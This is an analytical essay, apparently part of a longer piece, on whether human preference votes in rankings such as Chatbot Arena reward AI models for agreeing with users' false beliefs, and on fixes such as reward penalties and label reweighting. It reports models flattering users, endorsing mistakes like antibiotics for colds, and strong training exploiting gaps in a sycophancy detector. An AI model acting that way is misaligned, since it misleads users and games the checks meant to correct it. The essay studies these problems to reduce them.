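Suppose model A is slightly better than model B on ordinary prompts, and one prompt in ten contains a false belief, such as that antibiotics cure colds. Model A usually corrects the belief, while model B usually agrees with it. All figures in this example are invented for illustration.

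| | Voters reward corrections | Voters resent corrections |
|---|---|---|
| A's wins on ordinary prompts (90% of votes) | 52% | 52% |
| A's wins on prompts with a false belief (10% of votes) | 75% | 35% |
| A's wins overall | 54.3% | 50.3% |
| A's lead | 30 points | 2 points |

If voters resent A's correct but unwelcome answers on a tenth of the prompts, A loses nearly all of its lead over B. If A won less than 32% of the votes on those prompts, B would overtake it.

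The real effect is probably smaller. In the Arena data that Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded, exactly one of the two answers agreed inappropriately in about a fifth of the conversations where the user made a claim. That is about 5% of all votes, if the team drew its full sample of 50,000 conversations. The answer that agreed inappropriately won 55% of the time. If voters without the bias would have chosen it only 25% of the time, a model that always gave the other answer in these pairs would lose about 10 rating points to the bias. But most models sometimes agree inappropriately. If one model gave the better answer in two-thirds of the pairs and its opponent did in the other third, the first model would lose only 3 or 4 points.

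### What Arena adjusts for

In 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, introduced an adjustment called style control. They added four features of the answers to the formula that predicts votes: length, headers, bold text and lists. In simplified form,

P(left answer wins) = σ(β_left − β_right + γ₁z₁ + … + γ₄z₄)

The β terms are the two models' scores. Each z measures how much more of a feature the left answer has, and each γ is the weight voters seem to give that feature. For length, z starts from the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by their combined length, so a gap of 20 tokens (words or parts of words) counts for far more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. The adjusted scores estimate how the models would compare if they wrote in the same style.

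Length mattered most. With the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang acknowledge that longer answers may also be better, in which case the adjustment removes some credit that a model has earned. It could also remove credit for correcting users, since corrections tend to be longer than agreement.

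In April 2025, Arena tried adding emojis and emotional tone to the factors its rankings adjust for. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. These figures don't measure agreement with the user, because the AI model that classified tone was told to ignore the user's messages. It would label a friendly correction "positive" and curt agreement that a user needs antibiotics "neutral". Very negative answers also beat neutral ones 54% of the time, which Arena attributes to users who ask a chatbot to insult them.

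Since July 2026, Arena has also offered an adjustment for correctness. AI agents pick out claims in each answer that they can check on the web and estimate how likely each one is to be true. The answer with the higher average likelihood wins a separate "factuality battle", by a margin that depends on the difference between the two averages. The adjusted score gives 25% of the weight to these results and 75% to people's votes. Visitors have to switch the adjustment on, and the standard ranking uses preference alone, according to Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards*.

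The factuality adjustment would only partly undo the bias in the example. If A wins 75% of the factuality battles on prompts with a false belief and half of the others, giving factuality a 25% weight would, by a rough calculation, raise A's lead from 2 points to about 6. Arena also treats a battle as a tie if one answer makes true claims and the other makes no checkable claims. A reply that just says "Good plan, feel better soon!" might therefore tie with a correct explanation of why antibiotics don't work on colds. Arena says it also looks at implied claims, so the outcome may depend on whether its agents treat the encouragement as a medical claim.

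None of these adjustments corrects for agreement with the user, and Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* doesn't appear to list one that does. In May 2026, Arena added terms to correct for two other biases it had found in some of its votes. One favoured the answer on the left, and the other favoured models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena could add a similar term for answers that agree with a user's false belief.

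Such a term would remove the penalty for correcting users but not reward corrections. In the example, A's adjusted lead would be 14 points, the same as on ordinary prompts, rather than the 30 it would get from voters who rewarded corrections. Arena would also need a reliable way to identify false beliefs in millions of prompts, and AI graders often disagree about which answers inappropriately agree with the user.

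Scale AI's rival ranking has a similar gap. Its *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes adjustments for length, formatting and loading time, but not for whether an answer agrees with the voter. Arena has also introduced AutoEvals, which rank models using reward models trained on millions of its users' choices, according to its *Product Changelog*. If voters favour agreement, these reward models could learn to favour it too.

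### What checks of the votes have found

Surge AI examined 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. Surge sells expert ratings, so it has a commercial reason to criticise a ranking based on volunteers' votes. The figure is also hard to interpret without knowing how Surge picked the votes and counted ties. A careful judge would disagree with about half of all votes cast by coin flip, so 52%, taken literally, would mean that the votes are unrelated to the quality of the answers.

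Some of the disagreement may be a matter of taste. In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (Zhao, Rush and Goyal, 2024), four computer science students rated answers to open-ended questions, such as how to improve education. They agreed very little, even with clear guidelines and unlimited time. Even a conscientious Arena voter could therefore disagree with Surge quite often.

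In Surge's two published examples, the winning answer got a fact wrong. One said that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, which has nearly twice the area. The other misplaced one of Dorothy's lines in *The Wizard of Oz*, and the correct placement seems unlikely to have been unwelcome. The voters probably didn't check the facts or didn't know them.

A smaller audit found more support for the voters' choices. *Search Arena* (2025) studied over 12,000 votes on answers from models that search the web, and three expert annotators judged 100 of the votes. Excluding ties, the experts agreed with the users 68% of the time. The researchers treat the users' choices only as evidence of what users prefer, not as correct judgments.

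*SciArena* (2025) summarises the results as showing that those users tended to prefer answers with more references, and that citations could sway them whether or not the cited pages supported the claims. A reply that endorses antibiotics for a cold could therefore gain votes by linking to an irrelevant medical page.

In some settings, however, voters seem to reward good evidence. On *SciArena*, a ranking site for questions about scientific literature, voters clearly preferred relevant and correctly attributed citations. They also gave length less weight (0.14) than voters on Chatbot Arena (0.25) or in the Search Arena study (0.33). *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that people judging research answers preferred fewer but more varied citations, and marked answers down when citations in the text didn't match the reference list. These comparisons don't show whether the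 difference comes from the voters' expertise, their motivation or the kind of question.

Arena's work on factuality is the largest comparison of votes with checked facts. Its agents labelled more than 2 million claims from about 130,000 ordinary battles and 40,000 involving web search. In the ordinary battles, 87% of claims were true and answers averaged five claims each. If errors were independent, about half the answers with five claims would contain at least one error, so voters have had many chances to reward accuracy.

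Across models, Arena found only a weak positive correlation between popularity and factuality. When it gave factuality more weight, most of the top models lost points. OpenAI's GPT models and the Grok models rose or stayed level, while Claude and Gemini models fell or stayed level. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's Ernie 5.1 fell sharply.

This doesn't mean that voters dislike the truth. Arena points out that a model can be perfectly factual by refusing to say anything useful, and that a long, informative answer has more room for mistakes. A correlation across models also doesn't show how people voted when one answer was right and the other was wrong. Arena could test this with the battles it has already labelled by measuring how often the more factual answer won, separately for prompts with and without a false belief.

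Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* (2026) shows that much about people's choices between AI models remains unexplained. Prolific, a company that recruits people for research, had 23,707 people in the UK and US talk to two unnamed models about whatever mattered to them and pick a winner. Its researchers tried to predict the picks from features of the conversations, such as length, hedging, sycophancy and AI-graded quality, but their predictions were never much more than 66% accurate. Adding a person's background or earlier judgements hardly helped.

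The remaining third could include a dislike of being contradicted, but it could also be raters being inconsistent. In the small study mentioned earlier, people who judged the same pairs twice chose the same answer 68% of the time. If they were equally inconsistent on every pair, they would pick their usual favourite 80% of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68), and a perfect predictor would be right 80% of the time. If they were certain about 36% of pairs and guessed on the rest, a perfect predictor would be right only 68% of the time. Prolific plans to have people repeat the same comparisons, which should help settle the question.

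Another Prolific result suggests that correct answers can be unpopular. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, got top marks for helpfulness and trustworthiness but ranked in the bottom half for preference. Prolific thinks people found them careful and clinical. People seem to have been reacting more to the models' manner than to being contradicted.

### Careless votes and biased ones

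Surge AI says that Arena's voters skim for two seconds and click, but it offers no timing data. In a smaller ranking project, described in *RSI Arena* (2026), the organisers counted a vote only if the voter had time to read both answers. After this and other checks, they kept 1,291 of 1,685 votes (77%) from a four-day event held at an AI conference and online. In a later round, 91% of votes passed.

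LMArena has argued that its votes are high-quality because people are unpaid, needn't vote if they are unsure, and judge answers to their own prompts. Those are good reasons to expect less careless voting. But having people judge answers to their own prompts (author-coupled rating) may worsen the bias against unwelcome answers. Someone curious about their cold might read both replies closely and still vote for the one that endorses their plan. They also might not vote at all, since *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) notes that voting on Arena is voluntary.

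Random voting narrows the gap between two models but doesn't, on average, change which one is ahead. If a fifth of the voters in the example choose at random and the rest reward corrections, Model A's share of wins drops from 54.3% to 53.4%, and its lead shrinks from 30 points to 24. But if voters are biased against corrections strongly enough, B ends up ahead.

Zhao and colleagues simulated two kinds of bad votes using 55,000 real ones from Chatbot Arena. In one simulation, they replaced 10% of the votes with random choices. In the other, a dishonest developer identified its own model's answers and voted for them. The table shows the effect on three models' ranks.

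| Model | Original rank | 10% random votes | 10% dishonest votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 21 | 21 | 17 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 39 | 34 | 28 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct | 36 | 41 | 29 |

Random votes moved one model up, moved another down and left the third in place, while the dishonest votes moved all three up. Together the three models appeared in under 10% of the battles, so they had relatively few votes, and leading models would probably be harder to move. A bias against corrections would also be much weaker than the bias of a developer who always votes for the same model. But like the dishonest votes, it would always push the same way, against whichever models correct users most.

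Arena has measures against careless and dishonest voting. In September 2025 it began removing votes from people with statistically anomalous voting patterns. This probably helps with people who click at random, but if most voters dislike being corrected, someone who votes against answers that correct them won't look unusual.

### Tuning a model to win votes

The clearest case of a developer catering to voters is Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. In April 2025, Arena said that the version Meta had submitted was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and that Meta should have made this clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena then changed its policies. According to Surge AI, when someone asked the submitted version what time it was, it replied with bullet points, bold text and emojis but didn't answer the question.

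When Arena adjusted for formatting, emojis and tone, Grok 3 and the experimental version of Maverick fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.7, which had a more neutral style, rose. Maverick's score therefore depended partly on presentation. This doesn't show that Maverick agreed with users' mistakes more than other models did, or that doing so would have won it votes.

The bias can influence which version of a model a developer releases, even if the developer doesn't intend to make the model sycophantic. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) criticised Arena for letting companies test models privately and publish selected scores, and argued that unequal access to Arena's data helped some companies overfit to the ranking. If a company tests many versions and releases the one voters like best, the process is similar to best-of-N sampling, with voters in place of the reward model. If the versions differ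 in how often they correct people, biased voters would favour the more agreeable ones.

Arena disputed much of the criticism. It estimated that choosing the best of 50 versions after 3,000 votes inflates a score by only about 11 points, and that the inflation disappears as new votes come in. It also pointed out that the paper's largest claimed gain from training on Arena data, 112%, came from a test judged by an AI rather than by human voters. Arena's policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still allows companies to test several versions, but Arena marks a score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released model.

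These are reasonable answers to the worry that a model may have scored well by chance. They don't help with a bias that voters share, because the new voters would have it too. Arena also says that any substantial gain in score must come from real improvements to the model, but this is true only if voters prefer better answers.

### Whether a few points matter

The gaps between leading models can be tiny. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) reports that removing two votes from Chatbot Arena, or 0.003% of the total, moved first place from one version of GPT-4 to another. In both votes, the version that moved up had lost to a much weaker model, once on a question about Python packages and once on a request for C++ project ideas.

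Neither prompt contains a false belief, so these votes look more like mistakes than signs of resentment. Tamara Broderick, the study's senior author, suggests in MIT's *Study: Platforms that rank the latest LLMs can be unreliable* (2026) that the voters may have misclicked, not paid attention or not known which answer was better. The researchers also searched for the most influential votes; removing two at random would almost never have mattered. On a platform with expert raters, they had to remove 83 of 2,575 judgements, or about 3%, to change the winner.

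When two models are this close, even a slight bias could swap their ranks. That would matter for publicity, but someone choosing an assistant would lose little by picking either one. A bias does more harm if it hides a real difference, as in the example where A's lead shrinks from 30 points to 2.

Arena's published margins of error don't account for this bias. Since November 2025, Arena has shown the range of ranks each model could hold given the uncertainty in the scores, but that range reflects only chance. With 100,000 votes between two models, chance typically moves the lead by about 1 point, so a bias worth 4 points could be mistaken for a real difference in quality.

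The best evidence against a large distortion comes from Prolific, whose researchers used AI models to score the sycophancy of answers in 49,383 votes. An answer's odds of winning were 1.33 times as high when its sycophancy advantage over its rival was one standard deviation greater. After the researchers adjusted for each model's overall strength, the figure fell to 1.12, which would turn an even match into a 52.8% win rate, or a lead of about 20 rating points. A one-standard-deviation increase in an answer's advantage at achieving the user's goal was worth about 43 points.

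Few models differ from their rivals by that much on average. Prolific recalculated its ranking of 51 models after removing the benefit they got from sycophancy, length and unfounded confidence, and the new ranking had a correlation of 0.99 with the old one. The top four stayed the same, but some others moved noticeably. Claude Opus 4.7 rose from ninth to sixth, and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from fifth to tenth.

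These results concern sycophancy in ordinary conversations, and much of that sycophancy was probably praise. Prolific didn't check whether users had said anything false, so a model that was unusually willing to correct people could still be losing votes on the few prompts that called for a correction. Any such effect may also matter more as models become more alike. Prolific found that the share of contests decided by surface qualities had risen from 6.6% towards 9%, because more pairs of answers were nearly equal in substance.

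## Does changing who rates, and how, reduce the bias?

Changing the rating procedure can help show where a bias comes from. If raters favour agreement because they share the user's mistake, raters who don't share it should favour agreement less. If they can't tell which answer is right, more time and better sources should help. But if they know the correction is true and still prefer the reply that agrees with the user, neither change will reduce the bias much, and developers would have to adjust for the preference after collecting the labels.

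### Separating the rater from the author

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that ratings favour agreement most when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers (the "author-coupling" conjecture), because that person shares any mistake in it. Independent raters are no more likely than anyone else to hold a mistaken belief such as that antibiotics cure colds.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that believers choose the agreeing reply 60% of the time and everyone else chooses it 35% of the time. If only believers rate, the agreeing reply leads by 0.41 on the Bradley-Terry scale. If independent raters are used and 30% of them share the belief, the agreeing reply wins 42.5% of the time, and the correction leads by 0.30. If 80% share the belief, the agreeing reply still wins 55% of the time. Independent raters would therefore help least with the most common misconceptions.

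Using independent raters also wouldn't help if raters choose agreement because it seems kinder to the user, since independent raters can be kind too. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people who imagined being in somebody else's quarrel favoured approval at least as much as people discussing their own. But those were separate studies with different replies, so they don't test the conjecture.

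Nobody seems to have directly tested whether people who didn't write a prompt are less biased against correct but unwelcome answers than the person who did. A test would have the prompt's writer and several other people judge the same answers. *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (2025) used a similar design to study style, with ratings from the person who took part in a dialogue and from three outsiders. But the researchers told the outsiders to judge as if they were the users. A test of the bias should drop that instruction for at least some raters, because imagining yourself as the user may bring back some of the preference for agreement.

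The closest thing to a test of the conjecture is comparing Arena, where voters write their own prompts, with Community Alignment, where paid annotators judge answers to some preset prompts. Arena's agreeability gap was clearly larger, especially on invalid moral claims. This fits the conjecture, but the two collections differ in many other ways.

Community Alignment's annotators also wrote some of the prompts whose answers they rated. According to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, each conversation had two to four turns, and annotators wrote every prompt after the first, so at least half of the prompts were their own. They also earned $28 to $90 an hour, went through training and attention tests, and explained their choice in 44% of comparisons. Any of these could have made them more careful than Arena's volunteers.

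The answers differed too. Arena usually compares answers from two models. In the first turns of Community Alignment, one model wrote three answers, with instructions to make them represent diverse values, and the fourth was a default answer from Meta's Llama model. The subjects differed as well, with about 37% of the Community Alignment conversations that Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded including claims about the users themselves, compared with 10% in Arena. The team suggests that the two groups of raters may have understood their task differently, with Arena's voters picking what they liked and Community Alignment's annotators thinking more about values.

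Like Community Alignment's workers, HH-RLHF's were paid, but they wrote their own messages. Their gap was slightly larger than Arena's, which is evidence against payment as the whole explanation. The result supports the conjecture only if the workers believed what they wrote, and nobody recorded whether they did.

Researchers could make a better comparison within Community Alignment, because the same annotators judged both preset prompts and their own. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, which provides plenty of data on how people respond to prompts they didn't write. The topics would still differ, and the preset prompts may contain few false beliefs, but pay and training would be the same.

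### More time, more sources and both sides of the argument

*Confirmation bias* reports two studies of people judging AI answers to questions beyond their knowledge. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, medicine or surgery, and Lojban, an invented language, and each had two possible answers. Participants knew that the AI was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and it was right on 75% of the questions.

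In the first study, 192 people answered four questions each. They gave their best guess, talked to GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, and answered again. Half of them first read arguments the AI had written for both answers. They spent a median of about seven minutes on each question.

The second study gave people much more help. It recruited 106 freelancers who had done well on a short version of the task, and gave each 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half also got a list of AI-written questions to look into, such as the exact meaning of a Lojban word. A separate group of ten did the research without seeing the AI's answer.

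| What people had | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| Conversation with the AI | 69% |
| Arguments for both answers, then conversation | 73% |
| The AI's answer, then online research | 74% |
| The AI's answer, research questions, then online research | 73% |
| Online research only (10 people) | 73% |

Anyone who accepted the AI's answer every time would have scored 75%. Participants in the first study started at 55%, so the AI helped them, but neither the conversations nor the research raised their scores above the AI's own.

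Seeing the AI's answer seems to have shaped participants' own research. In the second study, people became more confident in the AI's answer after researching it, even when it was wrong, although they had written down their own view beforehand and had good sources available. This also happened in the second wave of participants, who earned an extra $15 for each correct answer and could take longer than 20 minutes. The researchers suspect that confirming any of the AI's claims made people more confident in its conclusion. For example, if an answer says that penicillin kills bacteria and will therefore cure your cold, a search will quickly confirm that penicillin kills bacteria, which may make the false conclusion more convincing.

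People could sometimes spot the AI's errors. In both studies, they moved towards its answer less when it was wrong. In the first study, they ended up with the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the AI's initial answer was wrong, although in 20 of those the AI had switched to the right answer during the conversation. Reading arguments for both sides made people more accurate when the AI was wrong, but the researchers hadn't planned that analysis, and reading both sides had no significant benefit overall.

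The research questions may have failed because they weren't very good. Experts thought only about 40% of them were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction, and in the first wave, people who got the questions did slightly worse than people who didn't. Of the ten people who worked without the AI, two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people in the main experiment, but two others scored only 50% and 58%. This group was small and not randomly assigned, so its results can't show that hiding the AI's answer helps. The idea would be worth testing with more people.

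These studies used AI models from 2023, and their participants had no strong beliefs for a correction to contradict. The studies tested answers beyond the participants' knowledge, and participants trusted the AI too much. Unlike these participants, raters comparing two answers see both sides from the start. But they usually read the user's message first, and a confident claim in it might influence them as the AI's answer influenced the participants.

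An earlier study, by Bowman and colleagues in 2022, was more encouraging. People who consulted a model did better than either people or the model alone. *Confirmation bias* reanalysed the data and found that on factual questions, people who talked to the model for more than one turn were less likely to be right. People may have done well simply by answering when they knew the answer and deferring to the model when they didn't. That strategy would help less as models come to know nearly everything their raters know.

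Showing raters a debate between two AIs has also worked better in some experiments than showing them a single AI that had to argue for the wrong answer half of the time, but that is a weak baseline. According to *Confirmation bias*, no published method was known to have beaten showing human judges a leading model's preferred answer with its reasons. So there is some reason to show raters both sides, but little evidence yet that AI-written critiques would make their labels more accurate overall.

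For ordinary preference labels, *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports a clearer benefit from AI assistance. On uncontroversial comparisons, people working without AI tools matched earlier human labels 81% of the time. Agreement rose to 87% when people directed an AI annotator, and to 93% when the AI also retrieved suitable examples. On more subjective comparisons, the three figures were 76%, 77% and 84%. But these figures only measure agreement with the earlier labels. If the earlier raters had favoured answers that agreed with mistakes, a better tool would have reproduced that preference more closely.

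### Penalising agreement

If changing the raters isn't enough, a developer can change the reward. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from every reply that agrees with a false belief:

corrected score = r − λA

Here r is the reward model's score. A is 1 if the user's belief is false and the reply agrees with it, and 0 otherwise. The size of the penalty, λ, is just large enough to stop training from making agreement more common:

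λ = the larger of 0 and (1/β) × ln(M₁ / M₀)

β is the optimisation pressure. M₁ is the average of e^(βr) over the agreeing replies the model could give, and M₀ is the same average over the corrections. If all agreeing replies have the same score and all corrections do too, λ is just the reward tilt. With a tilt of 0.20, the penalty is 0.20, and an assistant that endorsed antibiotics 30% of the time before training still does so 30% of the time afterwards.

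The penalty can differ a lot from the tilt when scores vary. In the earlier leftover-pills example, the tilt slightly favoured corrections, but the formula gives a penalty of 0.38 at β = 5, enough to lower agreement from 75% back to 30%.

Shapira and colleagues prove that this is the smallest change that works, meaning that the resulting model stays as close as possible to the one ordinary training would have produced. The change doesn't make the assistant less sycophantic than before this stage of training. Working out a separate penalty for every prompt would also take a lot of computation, so they suggest a single penalty for all prompts with false beliefs. That keeps the average rate of agreement from rising, but agreement could still rise on some prompts and fall on others.

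The penalty requires a detector that identifies whether a belief is false and whether a reply endorses it. Suppose the detector misses one in ten agreeing replies, perhaps because they only hint at agreement. With a tilt of 0.20 and a penalty of 0.20, agreement rises only from 30% to 33% at β = 5. With stronger training (β = 20), it rises to 73%, and most of the agreeing replies are of the kind the detector misses. Shapira and colleagues warn that strong training exploits such gaps in a detector.

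People don't fully agree on what a sycophancy detector should flag. For *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026), three people used written guidelines to judge whether each of 48 interactions was sycophantic. Any two of them agreed 86% of the time. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.67, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed least (alpha 0.46) on whether the user had given the model a cue to follow. AI graders also agreed only moderately about which answers in the Meta study were at fault.

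Shapira and colleagues haven't trained a model with their penalty. The nearest test is Papadatos and Freedman's poem experiment, where a similar penalty worked. But they only chose among drafts, which is a milder form of optimisation than training.

*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) makes the penalty easier to inspect by building the reward from named behaviours, each with its own weight. Gemma, Google's open model, provided the labels and was instructed to follow the constitution that Anthropic wrote for Claude. Although that constitution discourages sycophancy, the weight on sycophancy came out positive. When the researchers penalised sycophancy instead, ratings of identical content depended less on whether the user had said they liked it. Developers can only change the weights of listed behaviours, however, so an unlisted bias could remain.

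### Giving some labels less weight

Another approach is to keep the scores but change how much each label counts. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest sorting preference data by whether the user's claim was valid, how open the user seemed and what the claim was about, then reweighting it so that the pressure to agree isn't concentrated where users need correcting. They haven't trained a model on reweighted data.

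Reweighting by validity could stop a reward model from learning a general rule to agree just because most users in the data were right. But it can't reverse a preference for agreement that raters show whether the user is right or wrong. Arena's voters tended to choose the more agreeable answer both when agreement was right (74%) and when it was wrong (55%), so any mixture of the two would still favour agreement. To favour corrections, a developer would have to discount particular labels from cases where agreement was wrong.

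Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, do something like this. They add a weight w to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(raters prefer A to B) = σ(w × (r_A − r_B))

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(θ − D)))

D is an AI judge's estimate of the probability that a cognitive bias affected the choice. θ sets how high D must be before the label loses much of its weight, and k sets how sharply the weight drops. When w is near 0, the formula gives each option a probability near 50% whatever the scores are, so the label barely affects the scores.

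With θ = 0.5 and k = 10, values chosen here for illustration, a label with D = 0.9 gets a weight of about 0.02, and one with D = 0.1 gets about 0.98. If three biased raters choose one answer and an unbiased rater chooses the other, the unbiased rater's label has about 18 times the effect of the other three combined when the two scores start out equal. The judge assesses the answer the rater chose, so a good choice on a question that usually misleads people keeps its full weight.

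Horter and colleagues tested this on trained models. They used questions designed to bring out textbook biases, such as anchoring (relying too much on the first piece of information). For each question, they marked the biased answer as preferred three times out of four. The table shows how often Mistral 7B, a small open model, then gave the correct answer on about 2,900 test questions.

| Training | Correct answers |
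|---|---|
| No further training | 42.4% |
| All labels given equal weight | 1.8% |
| Suspect labels given less weight | 67.6% |

With equal weights, training amplified the bias in the labels. Labels that favoured the biased answer 75% of the time produced a model that was almost always wrong. With five biased labels for every correct one, reweighting still gave 53.5%. A second small model, Qwen3-8B, went from 45.8% without training to 60.0% with the reweighted labels. After reweighting, Mistral's score on TruthfulQA fell by half a percentage point, which could be chance.

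The results are promising, but the researchers chose the preferred answers themselves instead of collecting labels from human raters, and the questions had a clear right answer. Real raters' preference for agreement is weaker and harder to identify.

The method also needs a judge that can recognise the bias. For the 21 biases that the judge identified more than 85% of the time, the trained model's accuracy was over 80 percentage points higher than with equal weights. For the four it identified less than 55% of the time, accuracy was at most one point higher. The team also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find cases where the judge was consistently wrong, and reversed its scores there. A developer worried about bias towards agreement would need similar checks, because commercial AI judges preferred sycophantic answers far more often than people did in the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues.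 Such a judge might give the least weight to the raters who chose the correction.

Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting an AI overrule people's choices can be paternalistic, but say they do so only where long-running psychological research has shown that people choose less rationally. This defence is reasonable when someone misjudges a probability. It is weaker when a rater knows that antibiotics won't help and still prefers the friendlier reply, because that rater may not be making a mistake.

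### Losing agreement that users deserve

A correction that makes assistants agree less could also make them challenge people who are right. Raters' preference for agreement currently partly protects against this. In all three collections in the Meta study, answers that wrongly challenged a valid claim lost more often than they won.

If a developer penalised agreement without checking whether the user was right, how much of their advantage rightly agreeing answers kept would depend on the data. In Arena, cancelling the advantage of wrong agreement would take a penalty of about 0.21, and answers that rightly agreed would still win about 70% of the time, down from 74%. In HH-RLHF, it would take a penalty of about 0.32, and they would win only 51% of the time, down from 59%. HH-RLHF's raters hardly distinguished between right and wrong agreement, so a penalty large enough to cancel the advantage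 of wrong agreement would also remove nearly all the advantage of right agreement.

The penalty that Shapira and colleagues propose avoids this in principle, because it applies only to agreement with false beliefs. But a detector of false beliefs will make mistakes, and such beliefs may be rare. If ten users in a hundred state a false belief, a detector that is right 90% of the time will flag nine of them, along with nine of the ninety who were right. Half of the penalties would be for agreeing with users who were right.

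It should be easier to avoid penalising courtesy, provided the sycophancy detector ignores it. *FIGS* (2026), a test of sycophancy over several turns of conversation, instructs its AI judge to disregard warmth, empathy and helpfulness. The judge looks for sentences the user could paste or act on that support their preferred cause, diagnosis or account of who is to blame more strongly than the conversation justifies. It would pass a reply that sympathised with a user about their cold before explaining that antibiotics won't help, but would flag a polite draft email telling the doctor that the infection is clearly bacterial.

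The "sycophancy direction" that Yang and colleagues found inside models may partly reflect warmth. A developer who penalised it might get an assistant that corrects people no more often but is less pleasant when it does.
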